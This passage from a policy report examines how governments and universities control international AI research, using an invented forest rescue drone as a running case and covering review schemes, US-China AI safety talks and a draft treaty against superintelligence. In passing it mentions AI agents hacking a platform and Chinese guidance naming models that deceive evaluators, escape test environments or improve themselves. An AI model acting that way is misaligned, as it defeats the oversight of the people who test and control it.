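The invented set of 10,000 joint AI papers, 200 of which involve sensitive material, can show how these tests differ. Suppose 2,000 of the papers have a partner with real military ties, and officials have listed the partners in half of those. Suppose also that all 2,000 come from countries that account for 4,000 papers in total. If sensitive work is spread evenly, 40 papers are worth catching because they combine sensitive material with a military-linked partner.

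The narrow subject in the table is the earlier example, reinforcement learning for moving vehicles where satellite positioning fails. It covered 150 papers, 50 of them sensitive. For the catch-all, suppose researchers know of a military use in five cases, four of which are among the 40.

| Rule (all numbers invented) | Papers covered | Of the 40 worth catching | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
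| Country | 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 100% |
| Listed partner | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 50% |
| Listed partner and any AI work | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 50% |
| Listed partner and narrow subject | 15 | 5 | 33% | 13% |
| Known military end use | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10% |

The country test catches all 40 papers of concern only because every military-linked partner in the example is in a covered country, and 99% of what it stops is harmless. Listing institutions doubles the precision but lets half of the 40 papers through. Adding a broad subject category changes nothing, while adding a narrow one exempts most of the harmless work but misses any work of concern that no one foresaw when drawing up the two lists.

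Real lists of institutions may do better than this, because universities with military ties probably do more defence-related research than others. The lists may also do worse, since a researcher can hold posts at two universities and a listed university can work through an unlisted neighbour.

Mistakes also affect different people under each kind of control. Under a country or partner test, a harmless researcher can lose a grant or a colleague. Under a catch-all control, a researcher who misjudges a partner can face prosecution. That risk gives researchers a strong reason to refuse doubtful requests, but does little to encourage them to ask officials for advice. Officials can reduce this problem by answering enquiries quickly, because they may know about a partner's military contracts and the researcher usually does not.

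### The forest drone with a listed and an unlisted partner

Suppose the American university's partner is either Shanghai Jiao Tong, which is on the Section 1286 list, or Zhejiang, which is not. Much then depends on who pays:

| Rule | Shanghai Jiao Tong | Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1286 ban (Pentagon grant) | Barred without a waiver | Allowed |
| Wolf Amendment (NASA grant) | Barred if bilateral | Barred if bilateral |
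| OMB proposal (any federal grant), if finalised | Barred without an exception | Probably barred without an exception |
| Catch-all (withheld policy or data) | Depends on known use | Depends on known use |

Other funding agencies have restrictions of their own. With private money, only the catch-all and the ordinary export rules would remain.

The three funding rules would stop the whole project, including conversations about PPO and other work that anyone can read. The catch-all would restrict only the material the universities keep to themselves, where a harmful transfer is most plausible. That is the better result for both partners. A listing is a good reason to look harder at who would receive the trained policy, and perhaps to withhold it, but not to forbid a joint paper on flying between trees. Zhejiang's absence from the list does not rule out risk, since a laboratory there could also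 have military clients.

Both universities have already flown drones through forests or similar clutter, and Shanghai Jiao Tong's flew several times faster than the rescue project would need. Either university would probably learn little from an American policy that avoids branches at walking or cycling speed, and the American team might well learn more than it shared. The same policy would be much more useful to a partner with military backing and no drone laboratory, and such a partner may not be prominent enough to be on any list.

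## Review of individual projects and researchers

Reviewers who look at each case separately can stop a project with an unlisted laboratory that has a military sponsor and approve one with a botanist at a listed university. But reviews take skilled people's time, and applicants have to wait for a decision.

Every review starts with a trigger, such as a subject code or a job abroad. A reviewer then judges the case using the applicant's disclosures and any other information available. The reviewer can approve or refuse it and, under some schemes, set conditions. Canada's rule for research grants leaves much less to judgement, because it mostly involves comparing the application with two published lists.

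The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reviews some proposals under its TRUST framework, and the US Defense Department rates applicants with a decision matrix. Britain vets foreign students and researchers through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The Dutch government drafted a screening law but has withdrawn it for redesign.

| | TRUST | Defense matrix | ATAS | Dutch bill of 2025 |
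|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Quantum proposal close to funding | Proposal for defence-funded fundamental research | Nationality and subject | Access to sensitive technology |
| Who decides | Team of NSF staff | Funding office in the department | Foreign Office | Justice ministry agency |
| Conditions possible? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Appeal | NSF's ordinary grant appeals (planned) | Under secretary for research | Request to the ATAS team | Courts |
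| Treatment of AI | Due in a later phase | Same as other subjects | Whole field covered | Named as sensitive |

### TRUST

NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes a decision tree with three branches. Security staff check the senior researchers' current posts and funding, and look for anything they failed to disclose. A team of five or six people, including NSF programme staff and subject experts, then considers whether the research itself could raise a national security problem. If the team is concerned, NSF asks the university for more information and the two work out how to reduce the risk.

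Zhang (2024) reports in *Getting to 'Yes'*, for the American Institute of Physics, that NSF's first check uses several government lists, including the Section 1286 list of foreign institutions. A tie to a listed institution leads NSF to discuss it with the researchers, whereas on a Pentagon grant it can end the project. Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's research security chief, favored conditions over refusals because rejected researchers might look for the money elsewhere. NSF might instead explain its concerns to the team, ask them to give up a worrying source of funds, or require more frequent reports.

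Congress asked NSF for a list of research areas with national security implications. NSF advised against making one after consulting JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. According to Keiser, JASON found that a list could lead to uniform rules that restrict some researchers too much and miss less obvious risks elsewhere. The 2018 attempt to list AI subfields had the same two problems.

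NSF's TRUST pilot began in fiscal year 2025 with quantum proposals that had already passed scientific review. Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024) reports that AI, machine learning and robotics were to follow. But TRUST was still a pilot in January 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published *Research Security* (2026). The report found that the framework did not specify risk factors, risk levels, when NSF would act, or what rights universities and researchers had to respond. NSF officials said they would write these down after the pilot and were handling cases ad hoc until then. Their options include restricting travel and removing a senior researcher from a project, which are serious steps to take without written criteria.

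NSF would also struggle to review everyone this way. It receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds more than 11,000. If a fifth of the funded proposals needed a team review, NSF would have to do about 2,200 reviews a year, or nearly nine every working day. Keiser told a National Academies committee that her office was "very nervous" about extending the approach to all grants.

### The Defense Department's decision matrix

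The US Defense Department's matrix sorts foreign ties by how much they matter. According to GAO, the main factors are membership of a foreign talent-recruitment programme that the US government considers malign, foreign funding, and affiliation with foreign institutions. Depending on what reviewers find, the department may require measures to reduce the risk, recommend them or ask for none. The department issued a new version of the matrix in May 2025, which its research agency DARPA adopted, according to COGR, an association of American research universities.

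An applicant can read the matrix in advance and see roughly how a past job or grant will count, which NSF's applicants cannot yet do. But Zhang notes that all the matrix's factors concern foreign ties, so two professors with the same ties get the same rating even if one trains drone swarms and the other studies soil. In the case of the forest drone, a reviewer using only the matrix would check whether the American professor held a paid post abroad, but not who would receive the trained policy.

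If the first check finds a factor that may need action, staff refer the proposal to grant managers in the relevant part of the department. The university can appeal the managers' decision to the under secretary for research and engineering. Researchers usually depend on their university to appeal, and people who spoke to GAO said that universities may put their relationship with a funder ahead of defending an employee.

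### ATAS

Britain vets foreign students and researchers by nationality and subject. Under the government's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, citizens of 38 countries are exempt, including the United States, Japan and the EU members. Most others need a certificate before they start postgraduate study or research in a listed subject. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence as a single subject, next to computer science, software engineering and mathematics, so a student of drone swarms and a student of machine translation need the same certificate. Research in other fields that uses AI can also require one, and the University of Oxford's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* gives medical research as an example.

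Applicants give details of their education, employment, published papers, funding and two referees, and describe what they will study or research. Officials check this against academic and official records and then grant or refuse a certificate. They cannot attach conditions to an approval, such as barring the student from handling a particular data set. Refused applicants can appeal by emailing the ATAS team, or wait 90 days and apply again for the same post or course.

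Applications rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, a minister told MPs (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Foreign Office rejected about 3% in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026). Some of the rejected applicants may be harmless, because officials also refuse applications that contain false or incomplete information.

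Ministers say that 98% of applicants get an answer within 30 working days. The underlying count is 670 late cases among 33,945 applications between January and mid-November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). This slightly understates the share of late cases, since the latest applications had not yet had time to become late. Delays used to be much worse. The Russell Group of leading universities surveyed 1,450 students and staff and found that student approvals took 53 working days on average, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’* (2023).

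The scheme also has gaps. A researcher on a Global Talent visa, which Britain offers to leaders in their fields, needs no certificate for research employment. A foreign partner who stays abroad and receives the trained policy by email does not need one either, though export controls may still apply to the transfer.

### The Dutch screening bill

In April 2025 the Dutch government published a bill to vet people before they worked with sensitive technology at universities and research institutes. It applied regardless of origin and named AI among the technologies, according to Computable, a Dutch trade magazine. Punt's *Opnieuw uitstel screening van wetenschappers in gevoelige vakgebieden* (2026) reports that the bill would have covered about 40% of newly hired researchers in science and engineering, as well as master's students.

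The education ministry expected 8,000 screenings and estimated that they would cost each institution an average of €865,000 to set up and €219,000 a year to run. The universities responded on the government's consultation site, Internetconsultatie.nl, that they alone might need several times as many screenings, depending on how broadly officials read the list of technologies. A separate submission, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Consultatie Wetsvoorstel Screening Kennisveiligheid* (2025), objected that the list was generic enough to cover whole fields.

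The education minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament in June 2026 that broad screening was not feasible. Her letter, Rijksoverheid's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), explains that officials had not found a good way to determine where screening was needed. The bill had left universities to designate their own sensitive departments. Legal analysis then showed that universities would have to publish those decisions, which would have shown foreign intelligence services where to look. Letschert wants the government to make the designations instead.

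Her ministry is now studying a narrower law. In late October she sent parliament a progress letter, *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (1848.nl, 2026). Days later, *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (Vox magazine, 2026) reported that she might exempt students and classify fewer subjects as sensitive.

Dutch universities already turn people away without the law. Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Hoger Onderwijs-, Onderzoek- en Wetenschapsbeleid* (2026), a second letter of June 2026, cites a report by the broadcaster NOS that hundreds of collaborations and job applications had ended on the advice of universities' own security teams. A government advice desk has issued more than 640 opinions in four years, or about 160 a year, which experts can plausibly handle carefully. But an applicant who loses a job on informal advice may never learn the reason, whereas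 the bill provided for a challenge in court.

### China's ethics re-review

China also requires expert review of some AI research, but mainly to protect people from the technology. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, an institution's ethics committee reviews research that carries ethical risks. Outside experts must then review any project of seven listed types. Several types are biological, such as certain experiments on human embryos. One covers algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and another covers highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

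The second panel has at least five experts and normally responds within 30 days. After approval, the institution's committee has to check on a listed project about every six months.

If the American university's partner were Zhejiang, the forest drone might need this second review, because it would fly itself close to injured people. The experts would want to know whether it could hit someone and whether a rescuer could take control. The entry for autonomous systems applies even without a foreign partner or a military use. The two kinds of review can conflict, because a safety panel has reason to ask for complete flight logs, while an American security reviewer may want those logs to stay in the United States.

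### Why dangerous biology is easier to specify

Reviewers in the life sciences work from much more exact instructions. A 2012 US policy listed 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. It also listed seven effects of concern, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Federally funded research that involved a listed agent and could be expected to produce a listed effect had to be reviewed for potential misuse.

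This works because a virus has a name and a genetic sequence that a laboratory can check. Researchers need physical samples, and comparatively few have reason to make a dangerous virus more transmissible. The nearest AI equivalent of a listed agent would be a learning algorithm such as PPO, which thousands of harmless groups use. The nearest equivalent of a listed effect might be faster flight through clutter, which many harmless groups pursue. Officials could list narrower effects, such as dodging gunfire or recognising tanks, but a rescue project's trained policy could help an army without producing either.

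Biologists also face more checks outside government than roboticists do. Righetti and Boulanin point out that the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks, and that robotics has no similar screening.

Even so, American policy in this area is unsettled. A 2024 policy extended the list of agents and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. He also told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. In June, *Overview of Research Security* (Barber, 2025), a set of slides by an NSF adviser, listed NSF's own work on such research as in progress. The science office missed its September deadline, and universities still had no replacement policy at the start of 2026.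 Naming agents and effects makes a policy easier to apply, but it has not settled how much risk the government should accept.

### Safeguards short of refusal

Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a continuum, so a project can share more or less without being wholly open or closed. Several of their measures suit a trained drone policy, and a reviewer can combine them with limits on who does which part of the work:

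- Splitting tasks. One university trains the flight policy while the other writes the software that plans the search. They agree on the commands that pass between the two programs and do not exchange the rest. This protects the policy, but the students on each side learn less from one another.
- Keeping the data or policy with one partner. The other partner can test the policy in simulation by sending observations to a server and receiving flight commands. With enough of these exchanges it could train a copy by imitation, so the owner needs to limit and log them. A server is no help in a forest without a radio link, so for field trials the owner's staff would have to bring the drone and take it home again.
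- Staged release. The team publishes the paper first, the simulator later and the policy last, if at all, and watches for misuse in between. OpenAI released its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in this way.
- Reduced functions. The team releases a version that flies only slowly. A speed limit added in software is easy to remove. A policy that trained only on slow flight is harder to speed up, although a competent laboratory could train it further.
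- Controlled access. The team gives the policy to named users who accept terms, much as a bank checks its customers. This works as long as none of those users passes the file on.
- A fresh review when the purpose changes. ATAS already has such a rule: a researcher needs a new certificate if the content or scope of the project changes, and a student needs one on changing supervisor.

Mayer Brown warns that each new security condition in a federal grant also increases a university's legal risk under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. A vague condition, such as a promise to "protect sensitive outputs", is therefore riskier for the university than a precise one that forbids sending a particular file.

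Researchers can adopt most of these measures before any official asks. Boulanin and colleagues call this responsible innovation, in which the people who develop a technology look for its possible harms and reduce them as they work. They distinguish misuse from accidents and from wider effects on society. For example, an army might misuse the forest drone by fitting it with a grenade, or the drone might accidentally hit the person it was sent to find. As a wider effect, cheap autonomous flight might make small wars easier to start.

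The SIPRI team wants senior academics to set an example, technical courses to cover the social effects of AI, and peer review to give students practice in considering those effects. It asks large companies to be more open about how they assess risk and to make independent testing safer for outsiders. It asks governments to pay for testing facilities and to help small companies, many of which said dual use was rarely a priority. The team does not expect self-regulation to be enough. A laboratory that holds back a policy can lose the credit to a rival that publishes one, so most will hold back only if others do.

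### The forest drone under review

Suppose the American university reviews the forest project itself before signing an agreement. Its panel has a roboticist from outside the project, an export-control officer and a former military drone engineer. The partner is a small foreign laboratory that is not on any list. The answers in the table are invented.

| Question | Answer | What the panel concludes |
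|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | Flying through woodland while rescuers search the pictures | The purpose is genuine, but armies need the same ability |
| What will the team publish? | The paper, training code and simulator, within a year | No limits needed on these |
| What will stay private? | Flight data and the trained policy | Concentrate on these |
| Could the partner get an equivalent? | Not quickly; it has never trained a drone policy | The policy might save it a year |
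| Who pays the partner? | A rescue charity and a firm that sells drones to the army | Ask what the firm gets |
| What does the firm get? | First use of any software the laboratory holds | The policy could reach the army legally |

The sixth answer changes the case because the contract of the partner's scientists gives the firm a right to the policy. Nobody has lied, and the scientists may care only about rescue. Checking institutions against a list would not have revealed that term.

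The panel rates the likelihood of misuse as medium and the severity as high, which gives 6 on Righetti and Boulanin's sample grid, a high risk. It approves the project on four conditions:

1. The American team keeps the policy and the full flight data. The partner can test the policy through a server, with a limit on the number of runs.
2. The partner writes the search planner and the rescuers' display, and receives only the commands it needs to connect them to the drone.
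3. The firm gives up its claim to anything from this project, in writing, before work starts.
4. After a year the panel considers whether to release a slow version of the policy.

These conditions reduce the likelihood to low and the score to 3. The grid marks that square as medium, but its key lists 3 as low, so the panel should decide in advance what a score of 3 requires. The American team must also check the export rules before the policy leaves the country, even on a drone that its own staff will bring home, because a withheld policy loses the fundamental research exemption.

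The professor receives the reasons in writing and can appeal to the university's head of research. The panel meets again if any of the following happens:

- the team wants several drones to coordinate their flight, or adds a simulated threat
- someone asks for a dropped load or a thermal camera on the control list
- the partner gets a new sponsor or appears on a government list
- a student with access to the policy takes a job at the drone firm
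- another laboratory publishes an equally good policy

The panel should relax its conditions when the last trigger occurs. Security reviews tend to add restrictions over time, and a university that never removes them will end up protecting material that anyone can download.

The existing schemes would have been less demanding. Reviewers using the Defense Department's matrix would probably have cleared the American researchers, who have no worrying ties of their own. If the project were British, a visiting student might have been vetted under ATAS, but ATAS would not have determined where to keep the policy. TRUST's security team could have asked most of the same questions, but its pilot does not cover AI.

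### Finding people who can judge

A panel like this needs people who understand both drone learning and military needs, and they are hard to find. Rijksoverheid describes expertise in technology, national security and geopolitics as scarce and scattered, and says the Dutch government cannot currently assemble enough of it. In Britain, the search for specialist advisers added to the delays, according to Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays*. In April 2025, NASA dissolved the office responsible for such reviews. In a small subfield, the people who know enough to judge a project may also be the applicant's competitors or co-authors.

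Reviewers depend heavily on what applicants tell them. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science adviser, told NSF that researchers would probably write proposals to avoid triggering a review, and that worrying details might appear only in later progress reports. Some applicants lie. *Identiteits- en documentfraude in de context van kennisveiligheid* (Huismans, Warnier and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Europe study for the Dutch government, found CVs that left out ties to defence institutions or left them untranslated. Nobody knows how common this is, because universities screen in different ways and no central body collects the cases.

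### Inconsistent decisions

One academic complained to Times Higher Education that ATAS covers computer science but not statistics, although much of machine learning could belong to either. In the United States, funding agencies accept different levels of risk, and Keiser worried that one researcher could face three different sets of conditions from three funders.

A matrix makes decisions more consistent, but only by leaving out facts that do not fit its boxes, such as the drone firm's contract. Panels could also improve consistency by publishing anonymised decisions with reasons, as courts do, for later panels to follow. Reviewers would have to omit some details, but a sentence such as "approved, provided the weights stay with the lead university" reveals very little.

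### Nationality bias

Whether someone needs an ATAS certificate depends first on their nationality, before anyone reads their research plan. A Chinese citizen needs one to study machine translation, while an American can study drone swarms without one. The Dutch coalition wanted to screen only researchers from outside the EU, but the government concluded that this would not survive a legal challenge.

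The best data on bias come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. China was involved in 570 of their 657 allegations of improper foreign influence up to November 2024, and most of the researchers in these cases identified as Asian. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation. If officials had opened cases against Asian researchers on weaker evidence, a smaller share of those cases would probably have ended that way. The result is some evidence against bias in the choice of cases, but it is weakened by the fact that NIH officials also decided which violations counted as serious.

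Outsiders cannot run even this test elsewhere. The other four agencies that GAO examined, including NSF and the Defense Department, do not plan to collect the data. The British government cites national security in refusing to publish figures on approvals and refusals for Chinese applicants, according to an answer to an MP on Parallel Parliament. Researchers who feel targeted may stop applying or collaborating even if the reviews are fair, and without figures officials have little evidence to reassure them.

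### Delay

The delays that do the most damage do not show up in an average. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP for St Andrews, said in the January 2026 debate that some applicants to the university had waited up to six months, and that a tenth of its ATAS students had their start dates affected. Start dates can be affected even if 98% of answers arrive on time, because a six-week wait is long enough to miss the start of term. The Russell Group had told her of companies that left university projects because they could not wait.

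Chamberlain suggested a longer but dependable target, so that universities could plan, and a contact to handle urgent cases. She described a Syrian academic at St Andrews who missed his father's funeral in Syria because leaving Britain would have meant starting his visa and ATAS applications again. When Chamberlain rang the Foreign Office, the person who answered did not know the department ran the scheme. The minister said the check took about 14 days once the case reached the right team, so at least part of the usual six weeks is probably spent in a queue.

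## Which AI safety research rivals could share, and which research some would restrict everywhere

Export lists, partner lists and university panels mostly try to keep knowledge from particular recipients. Governments could also sort research by its effects, regardless of who has it. Some knowledge makes everyone safer, even when a rival has it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give an example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and they were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

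Other knowledge might be dangerous no matter who has it, even the country that discovered it. People who expect AI to become far more capable than humans think some AI research produces this kind of knowledge, and a few want to stop that research everywhere.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues consider how joint research on AI safety could harm a country that takes part. Their paper, published in April 2025, describes four risks:

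- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead, through the results or through access to people and equipment.
- It could expose secrets about something else. Two countries that wanted to estimate how much damage AI could do to their computer networks would need to know a lot about those networks.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

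The first risk exists even without a partner, because a country could make AI more dangerous by doing the same research alone. The other three depend on who the partner is.

### Safety work that improves performance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the paper's example of safety research that also makes AI more capable. People compare answers from a language model, and a second network learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly, often using PPO, the algorithm in the forest-drone project.

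RLHF can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A laboratory that shared a better version of RLHF with a rival would therefore also improve the rival's product. RLHF itself is public, so this concern applies only to refinements that a company keeps private.

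Methods for testing models can also help make them more capable. Asking a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, which made the instruction useful to evaluators who wanted to know the most a model could do. Bucknall and colleagues report that developers have since built it into some of their models.

### Which areas suit rivals best

The paper compares four areas of safety research:

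- Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.
- Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or the steps to take when a model becomes too dangerous.
- Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research.
- Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

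Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, so it need not improve any model. Protocols can be based only on what both sides already know. Infrastructure is harder because it has so many uses. For example, a partner could develop a harmful system on a computing cluster built for safety experiments. Evaluations can show a rival how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities and give it a score to aim for.

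The table applies these criteria to one project from a favoured area and one from a harder area. The ratings are rough judgements based on the paper's reasons.

| Risk | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Testing how well models can hack |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Very low, since the check does not change the model | Low, though developers may train for a high score |
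| Help for the rival | Low, if both sides agree in advance what to measure | High, if the testers share ways to get the best hacking out of a model |
| Exposure of other secrets | Medium, since inspectors might see a data centre's security or learn about chip designs | High, if the tests draw on real weaknesses |
| Openings for harm | Medium, since a hidden flaw could let the rival fake its results | High with access to the other side's models, low if the partners only write questions |

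Verification does better on the first two risks but still needs precautions against the others. The paper suggests developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them. An evaluation project that tested whether models give false or biased answers would also do much better than the one in the table, because the partners would share few secrets and teach each other little about weapons. The choice of project can therefore matter more than the choice of area, as it does when officials try to control a whole subfield.

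The researchers do not estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area, weigh the four risks against one another, or claim that the list of risks is complete. They say rivals need not avoid the two harder areas. Two governments could agree with every rating in the table and still disagree about a project, because the country in the lead has the most to lose from helping the other catch up. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rate some risks differently.

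Some American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety without waiting for their governments to decide what to share. China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments spent much of 2026 negotiating over AI safety. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) closely matches the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

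A recent incident shows why such a channel might be useful. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, officials in Beijing would need to find out quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

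Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the next step would be shared protocols on uncontrollable agents and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. That fits one of the paper's two favoured areas. In November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing is one of the harder areas, but officials can explain how they organise a test without sharing the questions or the techniques, so the exchange would be more like work on protocols.

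Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. As he describes it, the agreement covers only major operations, so a single armed drone that steers itself through a wood would probably fall outside it.

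The talks left out the most contentious subjects:

- Export controls. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were not on the agenda for the AI discussions, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced chips.
- Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models on a large scale, which China denied. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that future meetings could take up distillation and the use of AI in weapons.
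- Joint research. The two governments announced no shared laboratory and no access to each other's models.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which each side pursues a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. The American and British safety institutes collaborated when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The United States and China have so far agreed only to coordinate, which carries less risk but produces no new safety research.

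Even coordination can reveal sensitive information. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could reasonably see that as a disadvantage of the talks.

The incident channel also needs a definition of an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Without a definition, either government could later decide that an embarrassing event did not count. Chinese guidance may offer some common ground because it names several risks American developers also worry about. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from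 America’s*, these include models that deceive evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much more restrictive proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think such a system could cause human extinction, whichever country built it. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and its rules would apply in every country that signed.

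The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

These limits would not stay effective for long if research continued. According to an estimate that the draft cites, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²², and anyone could then train it without approval. One invention alone, the transformer network design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

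The treaty would therefore restrict research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. It names four kinds:

1. better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs
2. ways to train such AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the computing limits
3. advances in making AI chips
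4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Signatories could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

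### Objections to the research restrictions

The computing limits are numbers that a developer can check, but the research limits depend on words such as "materially" and "significantly". The international body could clarify the definition and change it over time. That would help the rules keep up with the science, but a project that was lawful when it started might be prohibited a year later.

The boundary would be hard to draw for work such as RLHF. A better version could make models safer and also increase their general abilities, so it might count as restricted, even though Scher and colleagues want the halt to give people time to solve AI safety problems. The international body could classify such work as controlled and let it continue, but it would have to decide how much extra ability to accept in exchange for a safety gain.

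Enforcement would depend partly on watching people. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. According to the draft's notes, a few people with ordinary computers could escape detection. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching them later, when checking that approved training runs used only approved methods.

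Monitoring researchers would also achieve less if AI systems could do the research themselves. The draft gives this as a reason to act early, since officials would then have to monitor what existing models do as well as the training of new ones.

The restrictions would also limit scientific freedom much more than American export controls, which generally leave researchers free to publish their own findings. The closest precedent for the draft is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

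Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as in 1975, when biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. But they were setting rules for their own experiments, whereas the treaty would impose legal penalties on people who had not agreed to any limits.

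Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that building superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because it might give a handful of people unrivalled power. This reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and be very hard to control. Someone who considers that unlikely would, by supporting the restrictions, accept a large and certain loss of freedom to prevent a harm they think improbable.

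The treaty currently has little chance of adoption. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

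Verification research could still be worth starting now. Scher and colleagues say the field is at an early stage, and the treaty they propose depends on it. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the safer subjects for rivals to study together. Verification tools would also help governments check compliance with a much more modest agreement.

### The forest drone under the draft treaty

The draft treaty would probably not restrict the forest drone. Its software is for a specific task, and training a similar policy for the racing drone Swift took perhaps 30,000 times less computing than the monitoring threshold. A military drone that used the same policy would probably also be unrestricted, because the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, not the spread of weapons.

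The learning algorithm could be a problem, however, if the two universities improved PPO so much that general-purpose models could learn the same skills with a hundredth of the computing. The treaty might then require them to report the discovery and keep it secret, even from each other. American export law is almost the reverse, since it is stricter about an unpublished flight policy than about a published algorithm.

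## What broad controls cost research

In the invented figures for the forest drone, a ban was not worthwhile because it cost £400,000 in lost research. A real government would struggle to put a number there. Some lost research leaves a record, such as a rejection letter, but much of it is work that nobody starts. The costs are of six kinds:

- Projects refused. A funder rejects a proposal because of the partner, or a university ends a partnership that already exists.
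- Projects never proposed. The American professor hears that a colleague is under investigation and doesn't write to the foreign university at all.
- Compliance work. Researchers fill in disclosure forms, and universities hire people to check them.
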